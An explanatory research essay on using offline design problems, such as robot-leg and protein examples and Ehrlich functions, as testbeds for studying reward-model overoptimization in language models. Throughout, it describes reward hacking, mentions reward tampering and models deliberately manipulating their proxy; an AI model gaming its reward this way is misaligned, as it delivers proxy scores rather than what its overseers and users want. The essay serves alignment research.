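# Offline design problems as cheap testbeds for research on overoptimization

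## Offline design, learned proxies and overoptimization

Offline design, which most of the research literature calls offline model-based optimization, is the task of using only records of designs that have already been built and measured to find a better one. The design may be a protein, a chemical formula or the body of a robot. A program has to propose the new design without further measurements because they are too slow, costly or dangerous. *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, a review by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), contrasts this with online optimization, where the program can have a promising design tested in the laboratory and use the results to choose what to try next.

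The usual method is to train a model to predict scores and then search for the design with the highest prediction. The search often ends at a design with an excellent predicted score and a poor real one. Developers of language models have a similar problem when they train a chatbot against a learned model of human approval. In both cases, a program optimizes a proxy (the prediction) instead of the true objective (the quality people want), and past some point further optimization raises the proxy while the true objective stalls or falls. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) called this effect in language models "overoptimization".

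### The design problem in symbols

The program starts from a dataset D = {(x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N)}. Each x is a design, written as a list of numbers or symbols. Each y is its score under an unknown function f, the true objective. For a fluorescent protein, x is the sequence of amino acids and y is the brightness. Protein engineers ordinarily mutate and measure in rounds, and *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design* (2019) describes how a regression model can take the place of the laboratory measurement. Such a model is a surrogate, written f̂ here. Training chooses the f̂ with the smallest average squared error on the records:

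(1/N) Σᵢ (f̂(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

The search then treats f̂ as if it were f. In the plainest version it starts from a design in the dataset, often the best one, and climbs by gradient ascent:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η ∇f̂(xₜ)

Here ∇f̂ is the direction in which the prediction increases fastest, and η sets the step size. After T steps the program returns x_T. The number of steps is one measure of optimization pressure, meaning how hard the program searches the proxy.

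The true objective is consulted only at that point. In research the final check comes from an oracle, which may be a formula, a table of measurements, a simulator or another learned model. Programs commonly submit a batch of designs and are scored on the best one. For example, Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, score 128 designs per run and report the highest true value among them. This rule is forgiving because a run with 127 bad designs and one good one still scores well.

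### Why the search finds designs that only look good

Training with squared error fits the surrogate to the true objective only at the recorded designs. Elsewhere, its predictions will be too high for some designs and too low for others. A search for the highest prediction favors designs that the surrogate overestimates, so the predicted value of the selected design is biased upward even if the surrogate's errors average to zero across all designs.

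A one-dimensional example shows this sequence. Let x be a robot's leg length in some unit, let its speed be f(x) = x − x²/10, and let the dataset cover lengths evenly from 0 to 2. The best straight-line fit, which serves as the surrogate, is about 0.8x + 0.07 and is off by at most 0.07 over that range. An optimizer starts at x = 2, where the true speed is 1.6, and climbs the line in steps of 0.5. The true speed rises for six steps, reaching 2.5 at x = 5, and then falls. After sixteen steps, at x = 10, the surrogate predicts a speed of about 8, but the true speed is zero.

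Real design spaces have dozens or thousands of dimensions, which makes the problem worse. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, point out that valid designs often lie on a manifold with far fewer dimensions than the full design space. Most random strings of amino acids, for instance, do not fold into a working protein. A gradient step can easily leave the manifold, where there are no data to constrain the model's predictions. Trabucco and colleagues compare the resulting designs to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that an image classifier confidently gives the wrong label.

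Low average error does not prevent overoptimization. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects proofs that a program can learn some functions well on average, and optimize them easily when it can query them, but cannot optimize them to any useful degree from a feasible number of fixed samples. The samples determine the value of almost every solution but not where the best one is.

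Forbidding the search to leave the neighbourhood of the data would also rule out real improvements. In the robot example, it would keep x near 2 and give up the gain from 1.6 to 2.5. Trabucco, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Design-Bench*, the paper behind the field's standard benchmark suite, argue that this is the normal situation, because the best designs in practical problems tend to lie in the tail of the data. They also show how a program can legitimately find a design better than any in its dataset. Take f(x, y) = −x² − y², and suppose the dataset holds some points with a good x and some with a good y but none with both. A surrogate that learns the additive structure can combine a good x with a good y to give a better point than any it has seen. Fannjiang and Listgarten (2023), in *Is novelty predictable?*, describe the same dilemma for proteins, where a designer has to extrapolate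 to find anything new but is likely to get useless designs by trusting the model too far.

The severity of the dilemma depends on the dataset. Lyu and colleagues derive an upper bound on a surrogate's error in ranking near-optimal designs above worse ones, and this bound grows with the average distance between the near-optimal designs and the data. An upper bound does not prove that the error must be large, but the result is consistent with a search that does well near the data and badly further away.

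### Reward models, best-of-n and KL divergence

A reward model plays the surrogate's part in the training of language models. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, which is easier than writing an ideal answer from scratch. Developers then take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that gives a single number r, and fit it to the recorded preferences. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, set out the standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model:

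P(answer a beats answer b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

If one answer's reward is one point higher than another's, raters should prefer it about 73% of the time. Only the difference in reward matters, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the predicted preferences.

Developers commonly optimize against the reward model in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model generates n answers to a prompt and the program keeps the one with the highest reward, which requires no further training. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model's weights, over many small updates, to make high-reward answers more probable. In this context the language model is called a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer.

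KL divergence measures how far the optimized policy π has moved from the starting policy π₀. It is the average of log(π(a)/π₀(a)) over answers a that π produces, and it is zero if the policy has not changed. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. Many developers subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward during training to discourage the policy from drifting to answers where the reward model is unreliable.

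For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues compute the KL divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 nats for 1,000 samples and 10 nats for 60,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that this expression is an upper bound and not always the exact value. For example, if a policy can give only one answer, picking the best of 1,000 samples doesn't change the policy, so the true divergence is zero. More importantly, Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimization, and they advise against using it to compare the two methods.

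Within one method, KL divergence from the starting policy works well as a budget. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) study how large that budget should be, using a simplified model where the true reward of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution. The achievable gain over the starting policy then grows roughly as √min{log M, K}, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL budget. Once K exceeds log M, raising it further gains nothing and risks overoptimization. Even with a large enough K, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 40%, because the gain depends on the logarithm of M.

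Reward models no longer supply all of the training signal. For mathematics and code, developers can often use a program to check the answer. Liu and colleagues describe these verifiable rewards as a complement to learned reward models, which are still used for helpfulness, tone and other matters of judgement.

### The two pipelines side by side

| Part | Offline design | Training from feedback |
|---|---|---|
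| Object of the search | A design | An answer, or a policy that writes answers |
| Data | Designs with measured scores | Pairs of answers with a recorded preference |
| Proxy | Surrogate | Reward model |
| Usual fit | Squared error on the scores | Likelihood of the preferences |
| Search | Gradient ascent on the design | Best-of-n or reinforcement learning |
| Optimization pressure | Number of gradient steps | n, or KL divergence from the starting policy |
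| Source of truth | Measurement of the finished design | Human judgement of the answer |

The closest correspondence is between the two proxies, the surrogate in offline design and the reward model. Liu and colleagues call the reward model a "surrogate objective" and, like design researchers, see the danger in its error at the answer that optimization selects, rather than in its average error over the recorded comparisons. The two can also be fitted in similar ways, because a surrogate can learn from pairs too. Lyu and colleagues train theirs to rank good designs above worse ones and argue that this suits the task better than squared error, since search only requires a correct ranking of designs.

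The search rows match less well. Gradient ascent changes one design at a time, whereas reinforcement learning changes a single set of weights that governs the answers to every prompt, so an error it exploits on one prompt can spread to others. The measures of distance also differ. Offline designers are concerned with distance from the data, but KL divergence measures distance from the starting policy, which is a good stand-in for the data only if the compared answers came from that policy or a similar one. Kim and colleagues, who use the terms "objective hacking" in design and "reward hacking" in language models, propose as a direction for future work that cautious search methods from offline design could make language models safer.

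### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Goodhart's law, which comes from a 1975 remark by the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind this breakdown.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the proxy. If the proxy equals the true objective plus random error, selecting for a high proxy also selects for high error. A laboratory that takes one noisy brightness reading from each of ten thousand proteins and keeps the top one can expect it to be dimmer on a second reading. When the true objective and the error are both normally distributed, the expected share of the apparent gain that is real is Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)). If the noise variance is a quarter of the true variance, a reading 10 units above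 average corresponds to an expected real advantage of 8. Gao and colleagues point out that under these assumptions the true score keeps rising with the proxy, so this kind of noise can explain why the true score rises less than the proxy, but not why it would fall.

The effect depends, however, on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of goal and error and finds only a weak effect when the errors are normally distributed. If the errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, enormous errors are more common than enormous successes, and the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest proxy values.

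The robot with overlong legs illustrates extremal Goodhart, in which selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. In that example the surrogate was too simple, because the relationship looked linear in the data but curved outside them. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this from a change of regime, where even a correct account of the observed region fails because different rules apply beyond it, as when a leg grows long enough to snap. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional and extremal Goodhart to interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply and without warning. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in their experiments mainly to extremal Goodhart. They give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers are always better, which may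 keep giving higher scores to longer answers after the extra length has stopped helping.

Causal Goodhart arises when someone intervenes on a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Suppose the proteins with a certain chemical tag in a laboratory's archive glow more brightly because the most skilled team happened to use that tag. Picking tagged proteins from the archive would yield brighter ones, but adding the tag to a new protein would raise the surrogate's prediction without changing the glow.

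Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. For example, a company might pay contractors for the candidate molecules that its surrogate ranks highest. Contractors who learn how the surrogate works can submit molecules that score well but don't work. Gradient ascent has no goals of its own, so the designs that Trabucco and colleagues liken to adversarial examples are extremal cases in this classification. Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial effects from the language models they used in 2022, but they warned that their fitted curves may not hold for models that can manipulate the proxy on purpose.

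### Why the true score is hard to come by

To measure overoptimization, a researcher has to plot the true score against optimization pressure and find where the score starts to fall. Each point on that curve requires labels for designs or answers that the search has just produced. Holding out part of the original dataset does not help, because it tests the proxy where the data are, and the search has moved elsewhere. A new penalty or a different optimizer leads the search to new places, so the researcher has to collect new labels.

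This quickly becomes expensive with human judges. Distinguishing a 52% preference rate from an even split at two standard errors takes about 2,500 independent comparisons. Ten-point curves for five reward models would need 125,000 comparisons for a single method. Gao and colleagues cite small effects and the many measurements needed as reasons for replacing human judges with a large "gold" reward model. Aouad and colleagues still did so in 2026, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 comparisons. In the robot example, the true objective is a formula, so each point on the curve takes one line of arithmetic.

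## The argument for carrying results over, and what theory says it requires

When the true objective is a formula, measuring overoptimization costs almost nothing. A result about robot legs matters to developers of language models, however, only if it carries over. The argument that it does has two premises and a conclusion:

1. In both settings, a program optimizes a model that someone fitted to a finite set of records.
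2. The true score stalls or falls because of features that both settings share, such as a lack of data in the region where the search ends.
3. Therefore, the effect of a mitigation in one setting is evidence about its effect in the other.

Nobody seems to have published this argument in full. Its parts come from separate literatures, and there appear to be few explicit proposals to use design problems as testbeds for alignment research.

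### Who supports which step

Few dispute that both settings optimize a fitted model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) contrasts language models with other domains, where a program can often optimize the true reward directly.

The claim of a shared cause is more open to question. Kim and colleagues attribute the failure in design to uncertainty where data are missing. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) gives a matching account for language models trained on a fixed set of preferences, tracing reward hacking to statistical fluctuations that arise when the data cover only some of the possible answers. But the same paper lists other origins that researchers have proposed, including badly specified rewards and inconsistent human preferences. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, identifies the main cause as the compression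 of complicated human values into a simple proxy. Collecting more data of the same kind would not restore what the compression lost. The survey also treats reward tampering, where a system interferes with the process that computes its reward, as a closely related problem, but a protein sequence can't interfere with the formula that scores it.

Kim and colleagues come closest to endorsing the conclusion in print when they propose borrowing cautious search methods from offline design. They argue that reward models are uncertain and prone to hacking, and that reward hacking by a system of superhuman intelligence could be catastrophic. They report no experiment, and their proposal concerns methods, not testbeds. Conservative search could help language models even if design benchmarks were poor at predicting which version helps most. A design problem could also expose a bad remedy for language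 models, even if no method from offline design ever proved useful for them.

According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, most attempts to fix overoptimization already borrow from work on robustness and on offline reinforcement learning, the neighbouring field in which a program learns a policy from recorded behaviour. These fixes typically lower the predicted reward where the reward model is uncertain.

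*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) warns against assuming that caution always carries over. It studies language models trained in two stages. The first uses direct preference optimization, which fits the policy to recorded preferences without a separate reward model. A parameter β controls how strongly training holds the policy to its starting point. The second stage optimizes the policy online against a learned reward. Models with a more conservative first stage hacked the reward more in the second. The paper's explanation is that conservative training makes the answers less varied and so pushes them away from the reward model's training data. But its own measurements put the most conservative models slightly closer to those data (0.163 against 0.175), so the explanation is doubtful even if the effect is real. A design benchmark that ends after one offline search could not have revealed the effect.

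### How similar the two settings have to be

In *Closed-Form Test Functions for Biophysical Sequence Optimization Algorithms*, Stanton, Alberstein and colleagues (2024) set a permissive standard for similarity. They argue that a test function "need not correlate at all with downstream applications" as long as it shares their structure, by which they mean geometry. Their example is the Ackley function, a mathematical surface widely used to test optimizers. Its values mean nothing outside mathematics, but it has many local minima and changing curvature, as real problems do. They also point to the Ising model in physics, which predicts phase transitions despite being very simple. Their own test problems, the Ehrlich functions, apply this principle to the design of biological sequences.

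To support the study of overoptimization, the principle must also cover the surrogate's error. Stanton and colleagues want to compare optimizers that can query the function, so they care about the geometry of the true objective f. Overoptimization depends at least as much on the geometry of the error, f̂ − f, which describes where the surrogate is wrong, by how much, and in which direction. A function with realistic hills and valleys can still produce unrealistic errors. Stanton and colleagues left out measurement noise, competing objectives and environmental confounders on the grounds that these do not fundamentally change the search problem. That is reasonable for comparing optimizers, but noise and neglected objectives are two of the main reasons a proxy differs from the true objective.

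*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) offers a more general test of whether a simplified model can inform an argument. Its example is the claim that a rocket aimed at the Moon will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. A model for checking this claim can get most of the physics wrong, but it must include a moving Moon, a direction for the rocket and a travel time. These features are necessary but not sufficient, since a model with all of them might still treat the Moon as a point and so be unable to settle whether the rocket hits it. The paper also requires that someone chose the model as an attempt to represent the phenomenon. Chess is a bad model of a war between medieval kingdoms, for example, even though it is a good model of the game of chess.

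By this standard, a testbed for a mitigation must include a proxy, a search strong enough to exploit it, and the kind of error the mitigation is meant to handle. For example, testing a penalty on unfamiliar designs requires a problem in which the search can reach them.

### Three uses of a testbed

The least demanding use is to show that a failure exists. The robot with overlong legs is enough to prove that a surrogate can fit its data closely and still lead a search to a worthless design, but it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

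A testbed can also refute a general claim that a mitigation works. If someone claims that averaging five surrogates prevents overoptimization for any proxy, one design problem where it fails disproves the claim, even if the problem doesn't resemble a language model. But failures on proteins wouldn't disprove a claim limited to large reward models trained on human comparisons, because that claim doesn't cover proteins.

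Carrying over a ranking of mitigations requires the most similarity between problems, because the order of two methods can depend on how much of each kind of error the proxy has. One simple mitigation is to search less, choosing the best of 10 candidates by proxy score instead of the best of 10,000. In both examples here, true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In the first, the proxy adds independent normal noise, also with variance 1. The best of 10 has an expected true quality of about 1.1 and the best of 10,000 about 2.7, so the mitigation does harm. In the second, the mitigation helps. The proxy is exact for 999 candidates in every 1,000 and overrates the remaining one by a random amount between 100 and 1,000. The best of 10 has an expected true quality of about 1.5. A pool of 10,000 almost certainly contains several overrated candidates, and the proxy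 picks the most overrated of them, whose expected true quality is about 0.

Both problems have a fitted proxy, a search and an imperfect score. A researcher who knew only this could not tell which ranking to expect from a third problem. The theory of Goodhart's law helps by identifying which properties of the error change the result.

### Independent noise does not cause a decline

The formula given earlier for regressional Goodhart, where the proxy is the true score plus noise, takes only a few lines to derive. Let X be the true score, Z the error, and P = X + Z the proxy. Suppose that X and Z are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. To find the expected true score at a given proxy score, split X into a part proportional to the proxy and a remainder:

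X = bP + R

Choose b so that R and P are uncorrelated, which requires b = Cov(X, P) / Var(P). Because X and Z are independent, Cov(X, P) is simply Var(X), and Var(P) is Var(X) + Var(Z). For jointly normal variables, being uncorrelated implies being independent, so knowing the proxy score reveals nothing about R, whose mean is zero. This leaves

E[X | P = p] = p · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the two variances are equal, a proxy score of 4 means an expected true score of 2. The fraction is always positive, so, as Gao and colleagues noted, such noise cannot explain a decline in the true score. *Constructing Goodhart*, a forum post about the simplest model of Goodhart's law, argues more generally that adding unrelated noise of roughly constant size to a goal does not produce the effect, and that the best policy is still to maximize the proxy. A testbed whose only flaw is this kind of noise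 therefore cannot exhibit overoptimization, and any mitigation that restrains the search will seem to lower the true score with no benefit.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. If X and Z have covariance c, the fraction becomes

(Var(X) + c) / (Var(X) + Var(Z) + 2c)

With c = 0 this is the formula above. It can be negative, but only if the error varies more than the true score and tends to be high where the true score is low. For example, with Var(X) = 1, Var(Z) = 4 and c = −1.5, it equals −0.25, and a proxy score of 4 means an expected true score of −1. Even then the relation is a straight line, so the expected true score falls from the start, whereas in overoptimization it rises and then falls. To reproduce that pattern, a testbed needs true scores and errors that are not jointly normal.

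Majka and El-Mhamdi also prove that in the normal case the correlation between proxy and goal shrinks to zero among the highest proxy scores, even when the goal's value keeps growing, an outcome they call benign. In an experiment, a weak correlation between predicted and true scores among the top designs may therefore look like overoptimization even though the search is still finding better designs.

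### Heavy-tailed error defeats a KL penalty

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that the usual KL penalty may not protect a language model when the reward model's error is heavy-tailed. For any target reward and any limit on KL divergence, however small, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the limit. When true utility is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy cannot be noticeably better than it, so nearly all of the extra reward is error.

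The proof constructs such a policy by leaving the starting policy almost unchanged and giving a small probability, c/t, to answers with rewards above a huge threshold t. This raises the average reward by about c. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) · log( (c/t) / q(t) )

where q(t) is the probability that the starting policy already gives such an answer. Suppose that q(t) = 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed, and that the aim is to raise the average reward by 10. With t = 10,000 the new policy produces an extreme answer once in 1,000 times, at a cost of about 0.02 nats. With t = 1,000,000 the cost falls to about 0.0003 nats. If q(t) were e⁻ᵗ instead, which is light-tailed, the same trick would cost about 10 nats at either threshold.

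The theorem establishes that these policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that an ordinary KL penalty is more likely to let both the reward and the divergence grow, in which case true utility could grow as well. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence to a fixed target. A bounded or light-tailed reward function would rule out the problem, but clipping a reward can misstate the goal in tasks such as share trading, where huge gains and losses are real.

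They also prove that if error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, expected utility instead grows without bound as the KL penalty is relaxed. Slightly stronger conditions give the same contrast when the program keeps only answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises, the expected utility of those answers returns to the starting average if error is heavy-tailed and grows without limit if it is light-tailed. The tail of the error distribution therefore matters for best-of-n and similar searches as well as for training with a KL penalty.

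Kwa and colleagues tested which case real reward models fall into, using two open models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random strings of tokens and 16,000 strings written by a chat model. The rewards looked roughly normal, except that the larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. They also searched directly for high-reward strings. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would have gained only about 0.02 in average reward for a KL divergence of 13 nats, so the search found no way to reach extreme reward with little divergence. However, the search covered a tiny part of the space of possible strings, and both models are small by current standards.

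Light tails make it puzzling that Gao and colleagues observed a decline in true score. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is dependence between error and utility, but they allow that a better search might reveal heavy tails or that OpenAI's reward models might have differed from the open ones.

Kwa and colleagues give a small example of how dependence between error and true utility can limit the gains from optimization. True utility V is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy is exact for answers with V below −1 or above 1, and adds normal noise with variance 4 for the mediocre answers in between. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. But a very high proxy score is much more likely to come from a mediocre answer with a large positive error than from a superb answer. Working through the example shows that the expected utility of answers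 scoring above a threshold falls from about 0.74 to 0.34 as the threshold rises from 1 to 3. It then rises slowly towards 1, the top of the noisy range. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but among the noisy answers, those with V nearest to 1 need the smallest error to pass the threshold.) Light-tailed, unbiased error is therefore not enough to guarantee unlimited gains.

Dependence between the error and the goal can also make a search harmful when it would otherwise be useless. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a goal that is never negative and averages 1, with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest where the goal is smallest. As the proxy rises, the expected goal falls towards zero. Among candidates with proxy scores above 100, the expected goal is about 1/10,000 if the probability of an error larger than z is 1/z², and about 1/1,000,000 if that probability is 1/z³, which is a lighter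 tail. The lighter tail does more damage here, whereas a heavier tail is worse when errors are independent. A testbed that matches the tail of a reward model's error but ignores its dependence on quality could therefore get even the direction of an effect wrong.

### Proxies that omit something people value

So far the proxy has been the true score plus an error. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a proxy that has no noise but omits part of what people want. In its model, the world has L attributes, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point raising one attribute means lowering another, and each attribute has a minimum value. The proxy increases with some attributes and does not depend on the rest.

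Their first theorem is that if optimization of the proxy settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the program could lower it a little, spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy includes, and raise the proxy further.

They illustrate the model with a recommendation system that has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. No attribute can fall below zero, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The system starts with revenue and engagement at 2 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a total of 16. The best possible state has all four at 5, for a total of 20. A program that maximizes the proxy ends with revenue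 and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a total of 14.1. Along the way, utility can rise well above 16 before it drops.

A second theorem states when optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level. Provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough, this happens if and only if, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states at or above that level is compact, which here means closed and bounded.

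The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that this condition, compactness, is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it does not guarantee harm when the omitted feature has a floor. In his example, utility is x + y, neither feature can go below zero, and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Compactness holds, and maximizing x alone leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a utility of 4.25. That is a loss for someone who started at (3, 3) with a utility of 6, but a gain for someone who started at (2, 2) with 4. Compactness is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit, although proxies can clearly fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

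Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance holds if every optimal feasible state has at least one omitted feature above its minimum, and it implies that maximizing the proxy misses the best outcome. Actual Balance holds if some omitted feature is now above its minimum and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present state. Maximizing the proxy then ends in a worse state than doing nothing. The start at (3, 3) satisfies Actual Balance, but the start at (2, 2) does not. These results cover where optimization ends, not how soon the decline begins.

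The critique implies that a testbed's starting point matters. *Constructing Goodhart* reaches the same conclusion using the example of a nail factory that managers judge by the number of nails it makes. If the factory starts with a random mould that makes giant, useless nails, shrinking the mould improves both the number and the size. The proxy causes harm only once the easy improvements are gone and making more nails means making worse ones. A benchmark that starts from random designs may therefore show less overoptimization than one that starts from good designs, even with the same proxy.

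Ordinary offline design has no omitted features in this sense, because the surrogate learns from measurements of the same objective that the benchmark later checks. A reward model, by contrast, learns from raters, who may not check whether a fluent answer is accurate. A design benchmark without omitted features would therefore make some mitigations look more effective than they would be for reward models. Neth points out that optimizing a set of proxies together cannot fully solve the problem, since all of them can miss the same feature. For example, an ensemble of surrogates might do very well on a benchmark where the only errors come from scarce data, but fail to correct errors about a quality that no rater checked.

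### Why the true score can rise before it falls

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues explain the rise and fall geometrically. They study Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states and its actions affect where it goes next. They represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible policies then form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and a reward function is a direction in the same space. The further a policy lies in that direction, the higher its total reward. The angle θ between the true reward and the proxy measures how much they differ.

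In a two-dimensional version, let the true reward be x + y and the proxy x, so the angle between them is 45 degrees. The feasible region is x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and 2x + y ≤ 10. An optimizer that starts at (1, 2) moves straight along x until it reaches the edge at (4, 2), which raises the true reward from 3 to 6. To increase x further, it has to move along the edge to (5, 0), which lowers the true reward to 5. Inside the region, following any proxy less than 90 degrees from the true reward increases the true reward. At the boundary, the optimizer has to turn, and the new direction may lower the true reward. Sharper turns become more likely as optimization continues.

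To see how common this is, Karwowski and colleagues generated small environments, including grids, trees and random processes. They drew two reward functions at random, treated one as true, and made proxies by mixing in increasing amounts of the other. Across 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This percentage depends on the environments and mixtures they chose and is not an estimate for language models. Because the proxies were mixtures rather than models fitted to data, the experiments separate the effect of a wrong objective from the effect of scarce data.

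The geometry suggests a stopping rule that is guaranteed to prevent the decline if the angle is at most θ. The optimizer stops once the proxy gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. In the flat example, the gain is 1 per unit on the way to the edge and about 0.45 along it. The threshold for 45 degrees is about 0.71, so the rule stops the optimizer at (4, 2), just before the decline. In the experiments, the rule prevented the decline in every case, but the average loss was between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The rule therefore rates better if researchers score the absence of a decline than if they score the final true reward. The guarantee fails if the angle is larger than assumed, and estimating the angle requires some access to the true reward, such as expert judgement.

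### Errors from thin data

More measurements would fix poor data coverage, but not an omitted feature. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 proteins, all with a true brightness of 0, and each measurement has a standard error of 1. It has measured 900 of them 100 times each and the other 100 only once. The highest average will be about 0.3 among the well-measured proteins and about 2.5 among the others, so a search for the highest average will almost always select a protein measured only once. If the search first subtracts three times its standard error from each average, the best well-measured protein scores about 0 and the best of the others about −0.5, so the search selects a well-measured protein.

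The penalty works because the error is largest where measurements are fewest. It would not help if the laboratory had measured only brightness and the customer also needed the protein to be stable, because the chosen protein could be useless even if the averages were very precise. Liu and colleagues stress that language models add a further complication, because the optimizer determines which answers the reward model has to judge. A testbed therefore has to match language models both in where data are scarce and in how easily the search reaches those regions.

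### Building these properties into a testbed

Tails, data coverage and omitted features each affect whether a search fails and which mitigation helps, so a testbed has to reproduce them. According to the theory, it also has to reproduce how error depends on quality and have a realistic starting point. Researchers who work with a formula can control all five directly, but they need measurements from reward models to know what values to set.

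| Property | How to set it in a design problem | What to measure in a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Tail of the error | Add rare, very large errors to the proxy | Extreme rewards in large samples and directed searches |
| Dependence on quality | Make the error larger for poor or mediocre designs | Errors among good and bad answers, where experts can check them |
| Data coverage | Remove the best designs, or whole regions, from the dataset | Distance of optimized answers from the compared ones |
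| Omitted features | Train the surrogate on only part of the true objective | Qualities that experts notice and raters miss |
| Starting point | Begin the search from designs that are already good | Quality of the policy before optimization |

A researcher can refute a general claim using any values the claim covers, but ranking mitigations for language models requires values close to the real ones, few of which are known. Kwa and colleagues inferred, but did not measure, dependence between error and quality, which they consider the most likely cause of the decline that Gao and colleagues saw. Their measurements bear on the tails of two small reward models. Until someone measures the dependence, the safest rankings to carry over are those that stay the same when researchers vary both it and the tails widely.

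## Experiments on landscapes defined by a formula

In biology, a fitness landscape maps each DNA or protein sequence to a measure of how well it works. In a synthetic landscape that measure is a formula, so calculating the true score of any sequence takes little compute. The most developed family of synthetic landscapes for sequence design is the Ehrlich functions, which Stanton and colleagues built to share the geometry of problems such as improving an antibody.

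### How an Ehrlich function scores a sequence

An Ehrlich function takes a sequence x of L letters and returns either a score from 0 to 1 or minus infinity.

A table lists which letters may directly follow which. A sequence is feasible if it contains no forbidden pair of neighbours, and an infeasible sequence scores minus infinity. The rule represents the fact that cells cannot produce most random proteins, and a laboratory that orders a protein cells cannot produce learns nothing about how well it binds.

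Feasible sequences get their score from containing c spaced motifs. A motif consists of k letters, m, and k offsets, s, which give each letter's distance from the motif's start. The motif can start anywhere in the sequence. In an antibody, the counterpart is a group of amino acids with the right spacing to touch the target.

A parameter q, the quantization, sets how finely the function rewards a partly complete motif. The program counts the matching letters at the best starting point ℓ and rounds the count down to a multiple of k/q:

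h_q(x, m, s) = (1/q) · max_ℓ ⌊ (number of j with x_{ℓ+s_j} = m_j) ÷ (k/q) ⌋

With q = k, every correct letter counts. With q = 1, only a complete motif does. The full score multiplies the motif scores together:

f(x) = h_q(x, m⁽¹⁾, s⁽¹⁾) × … × h_q(x, m⁽ᶜ⁾, s⁽ᶜ⁾) if x is feasible, and −∞ otherwise

In this example, each sequence has six letters drawn from A, B and C, and the only forbidden pair is C followed by A. Motif 1 is an A with a B two places later. Motif 2 is a B followed directly by a C.

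| Sequence | q | Motif 1 | Motif 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AABCCC | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AABBBB | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AAACCC | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| AAACCC | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AABCCA | 2 | 1 | 1 | −∞ (C before A) |

Because the score is a product, how much a letter adds to the score depends on the rest of the sequence, which geneticists call epistasis. With q = 2, changing the fourth letter of AAACCC to B completes both motifs and adds 0.75, while the same change to CCCCCC adds 0.5.

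In this example, 377 of the 729 possible sequences are feasible. The share shrinks quickly as sequences get longer, and at 60 letters only about one random sequence in 3,000 would avoid the forbidden pair.

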